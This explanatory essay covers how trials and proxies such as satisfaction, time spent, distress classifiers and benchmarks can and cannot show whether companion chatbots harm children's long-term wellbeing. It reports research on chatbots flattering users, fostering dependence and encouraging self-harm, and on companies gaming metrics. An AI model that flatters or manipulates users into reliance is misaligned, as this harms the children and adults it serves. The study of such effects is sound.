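Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into a fatal rhythm. Patients who had more of them were more likely to die. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. It enrolled patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch.

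The correlation between extra heartbeats and death was real, but it came from comparing patients with one another. It didn't show that removing the extra beats would remove the danger, or that the drugs had no other effect on the heart. A regulator who looked only at heart traces would have approved drugs that more than doubled the death rate. Similarly, a chatbot could cheer a child up every evening and still cause her to lose friends.

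### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Once the proxy is known, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome. Write W for the version of the chatbot a child gets, S for the proxy and Y for the outcome. Then

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

The proxy must also predict the outcome.

Suppose the proxy in a trial is whether, at six weeks, a child still meets a friend outside school every week, and the outcome is whether the child is very lonely a year later. Of the children with the old version, 50 percent still meet a friend every week, compared with 75 percent of those with the new version. The table gives the share who are very lonely after a year.

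| | Old version | New version, criterion met | New version, criterion violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still meets a friend | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| No longer does | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All children | 20% | 15% | 25% |

In the middle column, the new version affects loneliness only by getting more children to meet their friends, so using the proxy leads to the right conclusion. In the last column, the new version still gets more children to meet their friends, and children who do are still less lonely than those who don't. But the new version also harms children in some other way, and loneliness rises from 20 to 25 percent.

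Lecture slides from the University of Washington list common reasons why a short-term proxy fails to predict a long-term outcome. The proxy may not be on the causal path to the outcome, or the treatment may affect only one of several paths. A safeguard that ends conversations at 10 pm might improve a child's sleep without reducing the AI's flattery, which makes the child's friends seem disappointing.

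Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's criteria aren't straightforward to verify, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". To check that requirement directly, researchers need a randomised trial that measures the long-term outcome the proxy was meant to replace. A proxy therefore saves time only on later products, after researchers have waited for long-term results on earlier ones.

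### The surrogate index

Several early measures together are more likely than any single one to capture a treatment's whole effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Applied to children like Nora, the method has three steps.

1. Find a long-term study that recorded both the early measures and the later outcome, and work out how the first predict the second. Suppose the result is: loneliness after a year = 10 + 0.5 × loneliness at six weeks − 0.2 × weekly hours with friends at six weeks.
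2. Run a six-week randomised trial and apply this formula to both groups. Children with the new version score 15 on loneliness and spend six hours with friends, which gives a prediction of 16.3. Children with the old version score 16 and spend seven hours, which gives 16.6.
3. Subtract one prediction from the other. The estimated effect after a year is 16.3 − 16.6 = −0.3, a slight reduction in loneliness.

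The two early measures gave conflicting results, since children with the new version felt less lonely but saw less of their friends. The formula combines them by weighting each according to how well it predicted loneliness in the past, so nobody has to guess which one matters more.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the formula from three other sites. The programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The effect averaged 11.7 points over the first year and a half, then faded. Using data from that same year and a half, the index estimated the nine-year effect at 6.1 points, close to the actual 6.4. With only the first three months of data, it estimated 1.1 points.

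Long-term wellbeing is harder to predict from early measures. In this test, those measures were employment, earnings and welfare payments, which closely resembled the outcome, and the first year and a half also counted towards the nine-year average. A six-week mood score has no such built-in connection with depression at 18.

Technology companies use similar methods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied the index to 200 experiments at Netflix. The index agreed with the two-month results about 95 percent of the time on whether a change had a statistically significant effect. But about 79 percent of the two-month results were not significant, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. The index identified 65 percent of the changes that would have been approved based on the two-month results.

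### Why companion chatbots strain the method

The index relies on three assumptions. The short trial must have no confounding, which randomisation ensures. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. The same early scores must also lead to the same later outcomes in the old data as in the new trial, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. If the trial doesn't include the long-term outcome, researchers can't use its data to check whether these assumptions hold.

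Prentice's criterion is doubtful here because Nora won't stop using her chatbot after six weeks. By the ninth month it may remember hundreds of things she has confided and affect her in ways that no early score could reflect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, lists this as an open problem. A permanent change to a product keeps affecting users after the experiment ends, which violates the classical assumptions.

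Comparability is even more doubtful. Suppose the long-term data come from before companion chatbots existed. A child who felt less lonely after six weeks had usually made a friend, and the friend was often still there a year later. Now she may feel less lonely because she counts the chatbot as company. If that kind of relief says less about the following year, the weight on early loneliness might be 0.1 instead of 0.5. The estimated effect would then be

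0.1 × (−1) − 0.2 × (−1) = +0.1,

and the apparent benefit has become a small harm. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but not when a company switches to clickbait.

Confounding can also make the old data misleading. Children with supportive parents may both see more of their friends and be happier a year later, so the formula would overestimate how much seeing friends adds to happiness. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden causes can make the method fail even when the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures. A change might then raise engagement in the short term but lower it in the long term.

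Such reversals seem to be rare in the technology industry. Most participants in the workshop did not consider them a common problem, and Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. In one exception, Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The workshop participants also warned that simple proxies can be unreliable for new products and radical changes.

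The industry has a good record of using short-term signs to predict business outcomes, such as how many people still use a service six months later. A chatbot that made children dependent on it would score well on that measure in both the short and long term.

### Time spent

Lawmakers treat time spent in conversation as a rough proxy for harm. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a June 2026 draft of SB 1119 set default limits for children of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. These limits would have allowed Nora's hour an evening.

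Companies automatically record how long people use an AI system, and some harms, such as lost sleep, are bound to increase with that time. But the trials with ChatGPT users didn't establish that heavy use makes people lonelier.

The time people spend on a product at first doesn't even reliably predict the time they spend on it later. Sigerson and colleagues recount that when Facebook began sending people only the most relevant notifications, their time spent fell at first but was higher than the control group's after a year. A fall in chatbot use is also ambiguous, since a child may have found friends or given up on a chatbot that lectured her. A regulator could reasonably investigate a jump in conversations at 3 am, but could not reasonably treat low average use as proof of safety.

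### Satisfaction

Asking users whether a chatbot is good for them is easy but can produce badly misleading answers, as a series of experiments at Stanford shows. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They then tested how such replies affected 2,405 Americans.

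In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to take their side or not. People whose chatbot took their side became about one point more convinced that they were right, on a seven-point scale. They also became about half a point, or 10 percent, less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9 percent higher for quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions, according to the study's 2025 preprint.

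The other participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 28 percent in one experiment and 21 percent in another. The effect did not change significantly when the reply had a more machine-like tone or when participants were told that a person had written it.

The experiments have two important weaknesses. They measured participants' intentions and did not check whether anyone later apologised. Also, according to the preprint, the other chatbot in the live experiment was not neutral but was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap in willingness to make peace may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, and some of the difference in ratings from people disliking criticism. Even so, a regulator who compared these two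 chatbots by user satisfaction would have chosen the one that left people less willing to make peace.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, in which 92 percent of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice called the advice helpful. This is the most reassuring figure about young people, but it is hard to interpret. In RAND's announcement of the survey, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the researchers caution that it may reflect flattery instead of good advice. Because so many users answered favourably, the question also leaves little room to distinguish an excellent chatbot from a mediocre one.

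Satisfaction also changes with use. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people came to like their chatbot less while growing more attached to it, so a rating from the first day would not have shown either trend.

### Emotional dependence

An advantage of using emotional dependence as a proxy for later loneliness or depression is that it changes early. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment differed between versions of the chatbot within a month, but wellbeing did not.

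Early attachment to an AI system may lead to harm later, or it may not be strong enough to do harm. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around wellbeing, calls for tests of whether repeated conversations deepen reliance, and for follow-ups days or weeks later. To show that dependence predicts long-term harm, researchers would also have to test whether versions of a system that increase attachment in the first month leave people worse off after a year.

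### Time with people and sleep

Contact with other people has the strongest theoretical case as a short-term sign of long-term wellbeing, because the main fear about companion chatbots is that they replace it. People who gave up AI for two weeks reported more contact and less loneliness. Among Character.AI users, time with people explained part of the link between intense use and lower wellbeing.

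However, contact and loneliness don't always move in opposite directions. Both fell during the trial by Fang and colleagues, so a researcher who measured only contact might have concluded that people were getting lonelier. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a flattering chatbot can make people less satisfied with their social lives without reducing the time they spend with others. Researchers who use contact as a proxy should also ask people how satisfying it was.

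Sleep is easy to track, and a companion that is available all night could disturb it by keeping users awake. But the evidence is weak, because the British teenagers who reported sleeping better had limited their use of social media, not chatbots. A useful trial would restrict chatbots at night, measure sleep for a few weeks and then check whether mood had improved months later. Sleep would still be a poor proxy for the wellbeing of a child who spends every afternoon alone with a chatbot but goes to bed at nine.

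### Seeking help

Nearly two thirds of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it, according to McBain and colleagues. However, young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely to use chatbots for advice, with 1.89 times the odds of those who had not. Chatbots may therefore not be keeping young people away from human help, since those who are troubled may simply look for help wherever they can.

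A change in help-seeking is hard to interpret. If twice as many children contact a counsellor after a chatbot is updated, the chatbot may have persuaded children who had kept silent to speak up, or it may have made more children miserable. The measure is much clearer for children who have told the chatbot they are thinking of suicide. It is desirable for them to reach a person quickly, so researchers could compare how many do so with each version.

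### Distress detected in conversations

A company can run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over every conversation to look for signs of distress or reliance. This requires no questionnaires and would show changes within days.

When distress is rare, false alarms can hide a large increase in it. Suppose that 1 percent of conversations involve real distress, and that the classifier catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 90 correctly and 495 wrongly. If distress then doubles to 2 percent, the number of flagged conversations rises from 585 to 670, or about 15 percent. A company could truthfully report this small rise even though twice as many conversations involved distress.

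Reliance is harder to classify than distress. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that their scores were valid for concrete categories of harm but much less so for categories that depend on norms or context. A plain statement of suicidal intent is concrete, but the meaning of "I talk to you every night" depends on context, because it could come from a child with no one else to talk to or from one who likes to chat before bed.

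A new version can also change what children write without changing how they feel. If a chatbot responds coldly to confessions, children will confess less, and the classifier will detect less distress. Companies can exploit weaknesses like this in almost any proxy. The experts at the platform workshop called this "metric gaming" and gave the example of a team that knows activity on day seven predicts activity on day 60. The team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day seven without affecting activity on day 60.

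### Validating a benchmark

A benchmark score is also a proxy, and the most convenient one, because developers can get it before anyone uses the product. To find out whether it predicts long-term outcomes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to systems with different scores and track their wellbeing over time.

One good design is a series of ten trials, each comparing two versions of a single product that differ in their benchmark scores. The participants would be adults who already use companion chatbots, and chance would decide which version they get. Researchers would exclude any version that handled suicidal users badly. After a year they would measure loneliness, and each trial would provide one pair of numbers: the difference in score and the difference in loneliness. Across the trials,

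difference in loneliness = b × difference in score + remainder.

Suppose b is −0.03, meaning that each extra point on the benchmark goes with 0.03 points less loneliness on the ULS-8. A version that scored 20 points higher would be expected to reduce loneliness by 0.6 points. The reliability of this prediction depends on the remainders, which are the differences between the versions' effects that the benchmark doesn't capture. The score is useful if the remainders are typically around 0.2 points, but if they are around one point, a version with a much better score could easily make people lonelier. Researchers could publish predictions for the last few trials before the results come in, which would be a harder test than fitting a line afterwards.

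Researchers would have to settle on a scoring method first. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found that the scoring method affected safety estimates more than the choice of prompts did, and that rankings in the middle of the table were unstable. Versions with widely different scores would therefore be the most informative to compare.

Researchers would also have to choose very few short-term scores. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index's weights from experiments takes at least as many long trials as the index has components. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has 809 metrics, so giving each its own weight would take at least 809 year-long trials.

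The same method could validate early questionnaires, but if one group happens to include more cheerful people, it will look better both at six weeks and after a year, even if the two chatbot versions are identical. Across many trials with small effects, these chance differences create a correlation between early scores and later outcomes that has nothing to do with the chatbots. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each trial's participants and taking the early measure from one half and the outcome from the other. Benchmark scores don't have this problem because they come from separate test conversations.

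### Why two or three systems are too few

A trial with 10,000 people and two chatbots might measure the difference in loneliness precisely, but it would provide only one comparison for validating the benchmark. If scores had nothing to do with loneliness, users of the higher-scoring chatbot would still be less lonely half the time, and three chatbots would fall in the expected order one time in six. With three chatbots, the correlation between scores and outcomes would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual level, compared with 0.63 for ten.

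Chatbots also differ in voice, memory and personality, and any of these could explain why one did better. Comparing two versions of the same product removes most of these differences. The ten trials should still change different things, such as flattery, reminders to take a break and referrals to other people. If all ten changed only flattery, they would provide little evidence about a benchmark that also scores other behaviors.

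Existing experiments are unlikely to provide the missing long-term evidence, because companies tend to stop tests that are going badly. That leaves more long-term evidence about improvements than about harms, and a regulator needs to know about the harms. In a validation study, researchers should keep following people after withdrawing a harmful version of the system.

No published study appears to have validated a short-term sign of how an AI system affects long-term wellbeing. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest. It randomly assigned people to five levels of friendliness in one model, but a friendliness score would not have predicted their wellbeing after four weeks.

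*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates potential harm by combining models' failure rates in adolescent mental health scenarios with estimates of how common each problem is and how many young people use each product. For scenarios involving suicide attempts, its estimate for gpt-5.6-sol is about 14 times its estimate for claude-sonnet-5. Some of that difference may reflect the products' popularity rather than their replies, and the paper cautions that the figure is not an estimate of observed clinical outcomes.

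## How large must a study be to show protection?

A year-long trial can validate a benchmark or test a safeguard only if it has enough participants to distinguish a harmless chatbot from a slightly harmful one. Most chatbot trials so far have been too small for that. Guingrich and Graziano, for example, found no significant effect of Replika on loneliness. But if Replika had made its users lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations, a simple comparison of the 155 people who completed the study would have had only a 24 percent chance of producing a significant result.

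Psychologists often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. The same mistake gives a company an incentive to run small studies, because the fewer people it recruits, the more likely it is to find "no significant harm".

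### Three tests

A claim of no harm needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening that a regulator would still accept as no meaningful harm, fixed before the study. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has drafted rules on such claims for medicines. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes three tests, which all use a 95 percent confidence interval but differ in where it has to lie. If d is the difference in loneliness, with positive values meaning that chatbot users are lonelier than the comparison group, and M is the margin:

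- Superiority (the chatbot helps): the whole interval is below 0.
- Non-inferiority (any harm is smaller than the margin): the whole interval is below M.
- Equivalence (any effect in either direction is negligible): the whole interval is between −M and M.

If a company says its chatbot "protects" users and means that it improves their wellbeing, the company has to show superiority over no chatbot. If it means that the chatbot does less harm than an older version, it has to show superiority over that version. If it means that the chatbot does no harm, it has to show non-inferiority to no chatbot. An equivalence test fits the narrower claim that the chatbot makes no difference, so a chatbot that greatly reduced loneliness would fail it.

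The table applies the tests to four possible results, with a margin of 0.10.

| Interval for d | Superior? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 to −0.04 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −0.06 to 0.06 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −0.08 to 0.48 | No | No | No |

The third chatbot makes people significantly lonelier and still passes two of the tests, because the harm is smaller than the margin. EMA stresses that passing does not automatically lead to approval. The fourth result shows no significant harm but fails all three tests.

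### From 392 people to 6,280

Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. With n people in each group, chance typically moves the estimate of d away from the truth by about √(2/n), the standard error. To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out:

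d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), so n ≈ 15.7 / d².

Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 392 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.05, a quarter of the size, requires 16 times as many, or about 6,280 in each group and 12,560 in total.

The same formula works for non-inferiority if the chatbot makes no difference, with the margin in place of d. A margin of 0.05 therefore also takes 6,280 people per group. If the chatbot increases loneliness by 0.02, the true effect is only 0.03 from the margin, and the trial needs about 17,400 per group. If it reduces loneliness by 0.05, 1,570 per group are enough, so a company with a better product can run a smaller, cheaper trial.

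Showing equivalence takes more people because both ends of the confidence interval have to stay within the bounds. Lakens gives 1,713 per group for bounds of 0.10, using a 90 percent interval. With the 95 percent interval that EMA expects, a study needs about 2,100 per group, or about 8,400 per group for bounds of 0.05.

Current chatbot trials are far smaller than this. The month-long ChatGPT trial had 981 participants, about 327 for each of its three types of chatbot, which was enough to detect a difference of 0.22 in a simple comparison. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a single chatbot session, aimed for 220 people in total to detect an effect of 0.30.

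### Starting scores, dropouts and schools

The formula would require about 350 people for an effect of 0.30. The breakup researchers presumably planned for fewer because they compared changes in each person's distress. Much of the variation in loneliness after a year was already there at the start, and adjusting for starting scores removes it. If starting and final scores correlate at r,

people needed = n × (1 − r²).

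With a correlation of 0.6, the 6,280 people per group fall to about 4,020.

Attrition pushes the required number back up. If 30 percent of participants drop out, researchers have to recruit 4,020 / 0.7 ≈ 5,740 per group. Attrition could easily be higher, as in the ChatGPT trial, which enrolled 2,539 people and ended up with 981. Recruiting more people makes up for the lost precision, but it doesn't fix the bias if the loneliest users are the ones who leave.

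Randomising whole schools is much more expensive. Pupils at the same school resemble one another, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred children from different schools. The number needed grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of pupils measured per school and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 100 pupils per school and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 2.98. The 4,020 children become about 12,000, from 120 schools in each group, and with 30 percent attrition the researchers have to recruit about 17,100 per group. Measuring more pupils at each school hardly helps, because with this ICC even an enormous school counts for no more than 50 independent children.

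Such a trial can still be worth the money, because a legislator needs to know what happens when a whole year group has companion chatbots, not just one child. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, suggests randomising groups to study widespread access to generative AI. He also points out that the effect of starting has to be measured in children who have never used the product, and the effect of quitting in current users. A company that wants to make claims about both has to recruit enough participants for two trials.

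### Careless trials look safe

Sloppy work in a superiority trial usually hurts the company, because it obscures the benefit the company hopes to find. But it can help the company in a non-inferiority trial because, as the EMA warns, a trial that can't detect real differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are.

Suppose a chatbot's true harm is 0.10, exactly at the margin, and the trial has 1,570 children per group. The chatbot should pass only 2.5 percent of the time. But if half the children in the no-chatbot group secretly use one, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.05 and the chance of passing rises to 29 percent. With four times as many children, the chance would rise to 80 percent, because the trial would measure the 0.05 difference, rather than the true harm, more precisely.

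The EMA wants researchers to analyse everyone they randomised, but to account for people who switched to the other product. It also considers a three-group trial scientifically ideal, because including a treatment already known to work shows whether the trial can detect an effect. A chatbot trial could include a group that texts a fellow student, since this reduced loneliness in the study by Li, Dunn and colleagues. If that group did no better than the group given neither a chatbot nor a texting partner, the trial's finding that the chatbot did no harm would not be trustworthy.

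### Is 0.05 worth worrying about?

On the eight-item loneliness scale, 0.05 standard deviations is about 0.3 points, which no child would notice. But suppose that scores are normally distributed, that 10 percent of children are above a cut-off for severe loneliness, and that a chatbot raises every child's score by 0.05 standard deviations. The average moves from 1.28 to 1.23 standard deviations below the cut-off, so the share of children above it rises to 10.9 percent, or about 9,000 more children among a million users.

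This argument is popular and easy to overuse. *Consequential (and inconsequential) environmental epidemiology* accepts it only if the small change is causal and there is clear, independent evidence of the harm it supposedly leads to. If everyone shifts equally, each of the 9,000 children has become only 0.3 points lonelier, and crossing a questionnaire cutoff does not make that a serious harm. But the same average shift of 0.05 standard deviations would matter a great deal if it came from one child in 20 getting worse by a full standard deviation.

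Social media researchers have argued for years about the smallest effect worth caring about. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the harms are large enough to cause changes at the population level. According to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, similarly argues that an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which many scholars would call trivial, could do substantial harm across millions of young people.

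*Meaningful Associations Redux* (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025) describes the broader dispute. Götz and colleagues urge social scientists to stop expecting large effects, while Primbs and colleagues reply that anyone who calls a small effect meaningful needs strong evidence and a reason that could be proved wrong. Some tiny effects clearly pass that test. Taking aspirin after a heart attack has a correlation of only 0.03 with avoiding another one, but it prevents 85 heart attacks among 10,845 people and is cheap. Ferguson, by contrast, recommends a minimum of d = 0.41 for practical significance, though he allows lower values in rigorous trials with outcomes such as death.

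Other researchers have chosen thresholds between these or far below them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of Character.AI users, set its smallest effect of interest at a standardised coefficient of 0.10, based on earlier research on technology and wellbeing. *Changing or stable?*, a study of adolescents on social media, used 0.05. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* based its threshold on the smallest change a person can notice, about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. It divided this by the five or so hours of leisure American adults have each day, and treated anything below 0.06 points per hour of play as too small to matter.

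A trial would need 93 people per group with Ferguson's threshold and 6,280 with a threshold of 0.05. A company that chooses its own threshold can therefore cut the size of its trial by a factor of 67.

### Who sets the margin, and on what grounds?

Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no theoretical or practical grounds for a threshold should use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 100 people per group, the equivalence bounds would be ±0.41 standard deviations, or about 2.6 points on the eight-item loneliness scale. Lakens's advice is sensible for a researcher exploring a new question, but it is a poor rule for product safety because the company with the smallest budget would get the widest margin. The EMA rejects setting margins this way for medicines. If no feasible trial can exclude a relevant difference, it wants companies to admit this instead of choosing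 a margin they can meet.

Under EMA's draft, companies should base the margin on what the difference means for patients, with advice from experts or patient representatives where clinical evidence is sparse. The margin should be smaller than the smallest change that patients consider important. Companies also can't justify a wider margin by pointing to benefits they expect elsewhere. A chatbot maker, for example, couldn't justify a wider margin on loneliness by saying that its product helps with homework.

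When a new drug is compared with an older one, earlier trials usually show how much good the older one does. Nobody has such a record for companion chatbots, so a new version may be shown to be no worse than the old one and still be harmful. Also, if each of ten updates is 0.05 worse than the version before it, the last is 0.5 worse than the original, even though every update was within the margin.

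The regulator should set the margin, because the company gains from a wide one. It should first consult clinicians, parents and young people, and they could discuss the margin as a number of children rather than a fraction of a standard deviation. Under the assumptions above, a margin of 0.05 allows up to 9,000 additional severely lonely children per million users. A margin of 0.10 allows about 19,000, and 0.20 allows about 40,000, which is hard to defend for a product that promises no benefit.

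### One child in six

According to *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions*, about one in six British children aged 7 to 16 has a probable mental health condition. If a chatbot makes these children lonelier by 0.30 standard deviations and has no effect on the others, the average effect is 0.30 / 6 = 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers would need 6,280 children per group to detect that average effect, but 174 per group if they recruited only children with a probable condition.

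The polio vaccine trial is an extreme example of this dilution. Dick and colleagues recount that the correlation between vaccination and avoiding polio was just 0.011 across everyone in the trial, because few people caught the disease. Ferguson estimated it at 0.74 among those exposed to the virus. *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used* makes the related argument that combining different groups and technologies in social media research can hide consistent harms in some of them.

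A trial of 12,560 ordinary children with an overall margin of 0.05 would include about 2,090 with a probable condition. In this group, it would have 80 percent power to rule out only harms of about 0.12 or more. A regulator who wants the same protection for vulnerable children has to require a separate trial or a much larger share of them in the main one. Showing that two groups respond differently is even harder. If half the participants are girls, detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effects on girls and boys takes four times as many people as detecting an effect of 0.2 in everyone.

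Researchers have to name these groups in advance, or a company whose trial went badly could search for one that seemed to benefit.

### Ten outcomes

The same temptation arises with outcomes. In the trial by Cachia and colleagues, the Flourish app improved some outcomes but not others, so an advertiser and a critic could each cite a true result that suited them.

Studies that claim a benefit usually guard against false successes by testing each outcome more strictly. A company that measures ten outcomes can test each at the 0.5 percent significance level instead of 5 percent. This keeps the overall chance of a false success at or below 5 percent but requires about 70 percent more people.

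To support a claim of no harm, a chatbot should pass on every important outcome. If a company could choose which outcome counts after seeing the data, a chatbot whose harm was exactly at the margin on ten unrelated outcomes would have a 2.5 percent chance of passing on each, but a 22 percent chance of passing on at least one. Requiring it to pass on all ten prevents this, but also makes it harder for harmless chatbots to pass. A harmless chatbot with an 80 percent chance of passing on each outcome has only an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing on all ten. Raising its chance of passing on all ten to 80 percent takes about twice as many people. These effects are smaller when the outcomes are related, as loneliness and depression are, but a regulator should still choose the few outcomes that matter most.

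Preregistration means publishing the outcomes, groups, margin and analysis before collecting the data, so that outsiders can check whether the company changed them. It has to cover the claim the company later makes. Guingrich and Graziano preregistered seven hypotheses, but none was about Replika's average effect on loneliness, and they set no margin for it. EMA says that companies can rarely justify turning a superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial once it has started. A company that tried and failed to show that its chatbot reduces loneliness can't then choose a margin and claim the trial proved it harmless.

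### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose that none of the 981 people in the ChatGPT trial had attempted suicide. That would be reassuring, but how reassuring? If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so the highest risk still compatible with the data is

3 / 981 ≈ 0.3 percent.

If a four-week trial of 1,000 users records no suicide attempts, the true risk over four weeks could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which among a million users would mean 3,000 attempts. This estimate uses the "rule of three", which says that when none of n people has an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had never had a disaster with a new operation and were tempted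 to call it safe. To exclude a risk above one in 10,000, researchers would have to follow 30,000 users without a single case.

Some teenagers attempt suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, so researchers would have to compare two small rates. If one teenager in 1,000 would attempt suicide in a given year without a chatbot, and using one doubled that risk, a trial would need about 23,500 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. If the usual rate were one in 10,000, it would need about 235,000 per group. Researchers would probably also exclude the teenagers at greatest risk, and would rightly step in when a participant was in danger, so even these numbers are optimistic.

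A well-run trial with a few thousand children per group can therefore rule out an average increase in loneliness, depression or lost sleep of about 0.10 standard deviations over the period it covers, and can do the same for a vulnerable group if it recruits enough of them. Detecting suicide attempts, psychotic episodes and other rare disasters requires monitoring all users after release and collecting detailed reports of individual cases. A single transcript of a chatbot encouraging a child to hurt herself can reveal a failure that a trial of 12,560 children might miss. But case reports would not reveal that a chatbot had made a million children 0.05 standard deviations lonelier, because no child would have anything unusual to report.

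## Does evidence about one version of a system hold for the next?

Even a trial with 12,560 children only tests the chatbot those children used, and the company may replace it before the results come out. In a French trial in early 2026, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). Fortune (2026) reports that half of the 12,365 participants got this instruction and the rest carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressed mood rose in the chatbot group, and life satisfaction fell. The trial is several times larger than those by Fang, Kirk and their colleagues, so a regulator should take it seriously, but it is hard to say which products it is evidence about.

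The trial was planned to run from 5 January to 28 February, according to its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. In late January most ChatGPT use was on GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February, during the planned trial period, and GPT-5.1 on 11 March (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). By the time Fortune reported the results in August, OpenAI had a new flagship model, introduced in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) less than three weeks after the Fortune report.

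Longer studies have a bigger problem, because the system can change more before the results are published. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users between September 2024 and May 2026 and published their results in September 2026. During those 20 months, the company closed open-ended chat to minors. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has also removed copyrighted characters and introduced a new model, PipSqueak 2, which users complained made characters repetitive and unlike themselves.

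### What can change

A product can change a great deal while keeping its name. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The August version behaved as the company wanted in 27 percent of them, and the October version in 92 percent. OpenAI ran these tests itself and chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so ordinary conversations would show a smaller gap. Still, a paper that says only that its participants "used GPT-5" omits an important detail by not giving the version.

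The model is one of several things that can change:

- **Model:** a new one may flatter more or less, or notice distress sooner.
- **System prompt**, the standing instructions a company gives the model: all the chatbots tested by Fang and colleagues ran on GPT-4o, but the share of empathetic replies was 47 percent for the text version and 29 percent for a voice version with instructions to be more professional.
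- **Memory:** from July 2027, California will require operators to switch off lasting memory by default for children, according to Eichen and Leong.
- **Voice:** in the trial by Fang and colleagues, people revealed more about themselves when typing than when speaking.
- **Safeguards:** ChatGPT redirects some sensitive conversations to a different model, so the one a user picked may not be the one that answers when she is upset.
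- **Users' habits:** of the 331 people in the study by Zhang and colleagues who were still using chatbots at follow-up, 173 had described companionship as part of their use at the start, and 217 did so a year later.

### When a result carries over

A trial measures how people react to what a chatbot does. Its result should hold for a new version that does much the same things, for similar people who would otherwise spend their time in similar ways. If any of these conditions changes, the result may not hold, even if the version number stays the same.

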